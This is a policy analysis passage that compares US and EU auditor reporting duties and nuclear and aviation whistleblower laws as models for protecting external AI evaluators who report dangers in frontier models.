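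Section 10A gives this immunity to the firm. If the partners decide that no breach occurred and a junior accountant writes to the SEC anyway, the section does not protect her. She would have to rely on an ordinary whistleblower law such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Supreme Court extended to contractors' employees in *Lawson*.

### Five reports a year

Auditors rarely reach the last step. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total, including those that companies filed themselves.

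GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, is old but remains the best account of what happens to these reports. It found that the SEC had received 29 by May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action. Some of the companies in those eleven cases had satisfied the SEC by fixing the problem, and others had stopped trading.

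The accounting profession attributes the low number of reports to boards usually correcting a problem once their auditor raises it. The SEC likewise argues that the duty gives auditors leverage over management. If they are right, the duty has most of its effect before anyone files a report, and counting reports understates its value.

Other figures in the review suggest that auditors also stay silent when they should not. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Five of the six settled cases ended in suspensions of one to ten years. The SEC was handling about 140 accounting and auditing cases in a single year, roughly as many as the section 10A reports filed in three decades. The comparison is rough, because auditors may never have detected many of those frauds and companies may have corrected others.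 But an auditor paid by the client has a reason to judge a breach immaterial, and section 10A leaves that judgment largely to the auditor.

### Article 12: the European duty

In the EU, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers must go to the authorities sooner. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) 537/2014 on specific requirements regarding statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014) requires them to report promptly to the company's supervisor and does not make them wait for the board to act first. They must report anything they learn during an audit that may lead to a material breach of the rules governing the company's business, or that may lead them to refuse or qualify an opinion on the accounts. They must also report material threats to the company's survival, even if nobody has broken a law.

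A good-faith report by an auditor or an audit firm does not breach "any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure". A similar rule would help an evaluation nonprofit a lot, because under the EU's whistleblower directive only a natural person can be a "reporting person".

Article 12 removes restrictions on disclosure, but it does not clearly prevent other claims, such as a defamation lawsuit. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) protects auditors of investment firms more broadly, because a good-faith report also cannot involve them in "liability of any kind".

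The EU audit regulation also makes it harder to remove an inconvenient auditor. A first engagement must last at least one year. If an auditor leaves during an engagement, the audit regulator must receive an explanation, and the next auditor must get access to whatever the previous one told the authorities. An AI developer has no such constraints and could replace an evaluator with one that knows nothing of the first one's findings.

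### Nuclear contractors

The US Energy Reorganization Act protects individual workers. OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* text defines "employer" to include companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licence applicants, and the contractors and subcontractors of both. These employers may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of nuclear safety law, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about the law before Congress.

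A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the burden of proof is the same as under SB 53. The Act also bars the NRC from delaying action on a substantial hazard because her complaint is pending. If she loses, the NRC may not treat that as evidence against her warning. An AI law should copy this rule, because a tester can be right about a model and still fail to prove why she lost her job.

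The NRC's *Employee protection* rule (Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.7, 2011) forbids employment agreements that "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from giving the NRC information about possible violations or other matters within its responsibilities. The word "discourage" covers clauses that merely make reporting unpleasant, such as a requirement to tell a manager first. But the rule mentions only agreements about employment, so it would not obviously invalidate a confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluation organisation. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is broader in this respect because it binds any person.

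A company that breaks the NRC's rule can be fined or lose its licence. Before NRC (2007) changed the policy, a plant's operator could be fined for a contractor's retaliation while the contractor paid nothing. The NRC can now fine the contractor as well. The operator's older liability is more relevant to AI evaluators, because a developer that had to pay when an evaluation organisation retaliated against a whistleblower would have a reason to discourage retaliation.

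The leading case involved a contractor much like an AI evaluator. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, wanted a licence for its Watts Bar nuclear plant. The NRC told TVA that employees had anonymously raised safety concerns, and TVA hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, for up to $3.6 million to investigate and report on such concerns, according to *Hill v. U.S. Dept. of Labor* (1995).

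In the retaliation case that followed, the Secretary of Labor ruled in 1989 that a complainant did not have to be an employee of the company accused of retaliating, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. The Berkeley tester would need the same ruling against the developer. The department's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter* lists decisions in the case from 1987 until a federal appeals court ruled in 1995. An AI model in dispute would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended.

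The same U.S. Department of Labor digest describes a 1993 case in which a judge rejected a doctor's claim under the Clean Air Act's whistleblower provision because the doctor was an independent contractor. The judge reasoned that none of the whistleblower provisions defined "employee", so the ordinary legal meaning applied.

### Aviation contractors

The aviation statute AIR21 forbids an airline, or its contractor or subcontractor, from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of air safety rules. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* summarises a 2023 case, *Printz v. STS Aviation Group*, about whether an airline can be liable to a contractor's employee.

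Printz was a mechanic for STS, a company that maintained Frontier Airlines' planes at Orlando airport. He raised several complaints with an STS director, three of which counted as protected reports. The next day, a Frontier manager saw him taking a break that the manager considered too long, and asked STS to remove him from work on Frontier's aircraft. STS dismissed him the day after that.

A judge rejected his claim against Frontier because Frontier did not employ him. The Labor Department's review board disagreed, holding that AIR21 protects an employee of any company in the chain and that an airline can be liable for retaliating against a contractor's employee. Frontier still avoided liability on that ground because its manager had not known about the complaints. The board sent the case back for the judge to reconsider whether Frontier was a joint employer and whether the complaints had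 contributed to the dismissal.

A request to take a tester off a developer's models is much like a request to take a mechanic off an airline's planes. If the developer knew that the tester had gone to the authorities, a law worded like AIR21 might let her sue the developer. But the board's reading of AIR21 might not survive in court. Judges have read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also lists contractors, more narrowly, and a court could do the same with AIR21.

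Some workers have won under AIR21. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2011) ruled for Michael Harding in a case against two aircraft maintenance companies.

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and described all three federal laws as protecting reports of any safety hazard, even if the hazard is legal. That description seems too broad for aviation. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the aviation law, AIR21, covers reports of actual or alleged violations of Federal Aviation Administration rules or federal air safety law, although the worker does not have to prove that a violation occurred. The difference may seldom matter to a mechanic, because aviation rules are so detailed that a dangerous repair probably breaks one, but it matters a great deal to an AI tester, who may find a serious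 danger that no rule covers.

### What accountants have and AI evaluators lack

Embedded evaluators are more like company auditors than the bank examiners Anthropic has compared them to, because auditors also work under an agreement with the company they inspect. To the extent that Section 10A works, it depends on several surrounding conditions that AI evaluators mostly lack.

Auditors are licensed, and the SEC can suspend those who keep quiet. A suspension of several years may end a career. No authority has a similar power to bar METR or a freelance biologist from testing models. Fines could replace suspensions, but a fine large enough to deter Accenture could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

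Auditors also have agreed standards, which embedded AI evaluators still lack. Section 10A requires each audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts. Without a similar requirement, an AI evaluator with a duty to report could avoid trouble by not running the tests most likely to reveal a danger. An evaluator would also need to know how much help with a weapon a model must give before the duty applies. If the threshold was vague and the penalty for not reporting was severe, evaluators might report every worrying result, and officials would have trouble finding the serious ones.

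The accountants' rules on independence are worth copying whether or not legislators adopt a duty to report. Under section 10A, the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of the company, appoints and oversees the auditor, so the executives whom an auditor may have to report do not choose the auditor on their own. The auditor cannot also sell the company services such as bookkeeping, and cannot audit a company whose chief executive worked on that audit for the same firm in the previous year. An AI developer could let a committee of independent directors choose its evaluators without waiting for a law.

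Somebody also has to act on the reports. According to GAO, SEC officials said they investigated every section 10A report. The EU's AI Office already has the power to do this. In the United States, the attorneys general of California and New York can pursue false statements, but no federal agency licenses frontier models. Even an established regulator can start to bring fewer cases. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* found that the SEC's accounting and auditing cases fell 68 percent in 2025, to a fifth of their annual average over the previous eight years.

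The nuclear and aviation protections depend less on licences and professional standards, because a worker can claim her job back without either. But the nuclear rule works partly because operators fear losing their licences, and AI developers need no licence to build or release a model.

### Would developers share less?

A duty to report takes the decision of whether to report away from an evaluator's managers. The Berkeley nonprofit may want to keep quiet to keep its access, but with a duty in place it could truthfully tell the developer that it had no choice. The tester would no longer have to risk her job to get the result to the authorities.

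One objection to a duty to report, as to carve-outs, is that developers would show evaluators less. A listed company cannot respond to section 10A by refusing an audit, because the law requires one, but a developer can refuse voluntary evaluations. A duty to report therefore probably belongs in laws that make outside audits compulsory, as Illinois's SB 315 does for large frontier developers. Those laws would also have to specify what auditors may see.

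Section 10A's design addresses part of the objection. A company can avoid a report by correcting the problem, and if it doesn't, it gets the first chance to tell the SEC. The report is confidential. The SEC receives about five reports a year from all the companies registered with it, so an honest company has little reason to fear one. An AI law with the same features would mainly threaten developers that knew about a serious problem and refused to fix it. A one-day deadline would also make it hard for a developer to delay the report until after releasing the model.

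Companies' main remaining worry would be leaks. Legislators could limit that risk by requiring evaluators to send reports to one office, with secure systems and scientists who can judge the results, and to leave out instructions for making weapons.

### Proposals for AI auditors

The seven-day referral duty in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act works much like section 10A. It would avoid one problem with copying the accountants' rule, because it would fall on licensed verification organisations, which would have something to lose by staying silent.

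The draft's trigger is narrow, though, because it requires both a breach of the audit rules and an imminent catastrophe. A breach of any law triggers Section 10A, and Article 12 also covers some dangers that involve no breach. A developer that had not yet released its model could argue that nothing was imminent, and an organisation that wanted to keep its client might readily agree.

Ganz and Koch's recommended wording for whistleblower laws and Gitau and colleagues' proposed changes to S. 1792 both follow the nuclear and aviation approach. Gitau and colleagues' version avoids two problems that contractors' employees face under the older laws: whether an unpaid evaluator is a "contractor", and whether the developer has to be the whistleblower's employer.

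The two approaches would work better together, because a duty on the organisation doesn't help an employee whose managers misjudge the evidence, and everyone who knows about the danger may be too frightened to use their rights as employees.

### The worked example under each design

None of these laws covers the Berkeley tester, because her nonprofit is not an accounting firm and the developer is neither a nuclear operator nor an airline. If the developer is publicly listed, section 10A would require its accountants to look into any possible breach of SB 53 they learned of. But the tester would be unwise to send them her results, because the whistleblower laws in her case don't clearly protect disclosures to an accounting firm. The accountants might also decide that the breach was immaterial. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the Legislature cut SB 53's fines for catastrophic incidents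 from $10 million to $1 million, a very small sum for a large developer, though lost sales or lawsuits could cost it much more.

Suppose legislators copied each design for AI evaluators, with the California Attorney General or a new AI regulator receiving the reports:

| Design | Who reports | Lawsuit over the report | Dismissal by the nonprofit | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | The nonprofit must, if the developer does not | The developer cannot sue the nonprofit over what the report states | No protection for the tester | No protection |
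| Article 12 | The nonprofit must, promptly | A good-faith report breaches no confidentiality agreement | No protection for the tester | A regulator learns why the engagement ended |
| Nuclear and aviation laws | The tester may | No express immunity | She can sue the nonprofit | She may be able to sue the developer |

Under a law modeled on section 10A, the nonprofit would report the false safety statement to the developer's board. If the board did not notify the regulator within one business day, the nonprofit would have to send its own report by the end of the next business day. The law would need to replace section 10A's test of a material effect on the accounts with something like a material effect on public safety. The dangerous capability alone would not trigger the duty, because it breaks no law. A law modeled on Article 12 could cover the capability too, if it defined "material threat"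 as a threat to the public instead of to the company's survival.

If the nonprofit's managers decided not to report, the tester would need protection like that of nuclear or aviation contractors' employees. She could then go to the regulator herself, and the nonprofit could not lawfully dismiss her for it. If the developer asked the nonprofit to stop her from testing its models, she could cite the reasoning in *Printz*, provided she could show the developer knew about her report. If the developer shut out the whole nonprofit, it might argue that it had not changed the terms of her employment. It might also deny that an unpaid nonprofit was its contractor.

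The freelance biologist would gain the least if a legislature copied these laws unchanged. She is not a registered firm, so a duty modelled on section 10A would not apply to her. Article 12 covers auditors who practise alone only if they have a professional licence, and nobody issues one for testing AI models. The nuclear and aviation laws protect employees, and a judge could treat her as the Labor Department's judge treated the doctor in 1993. To protect her, a legislature would have to name freelance testers in the law.
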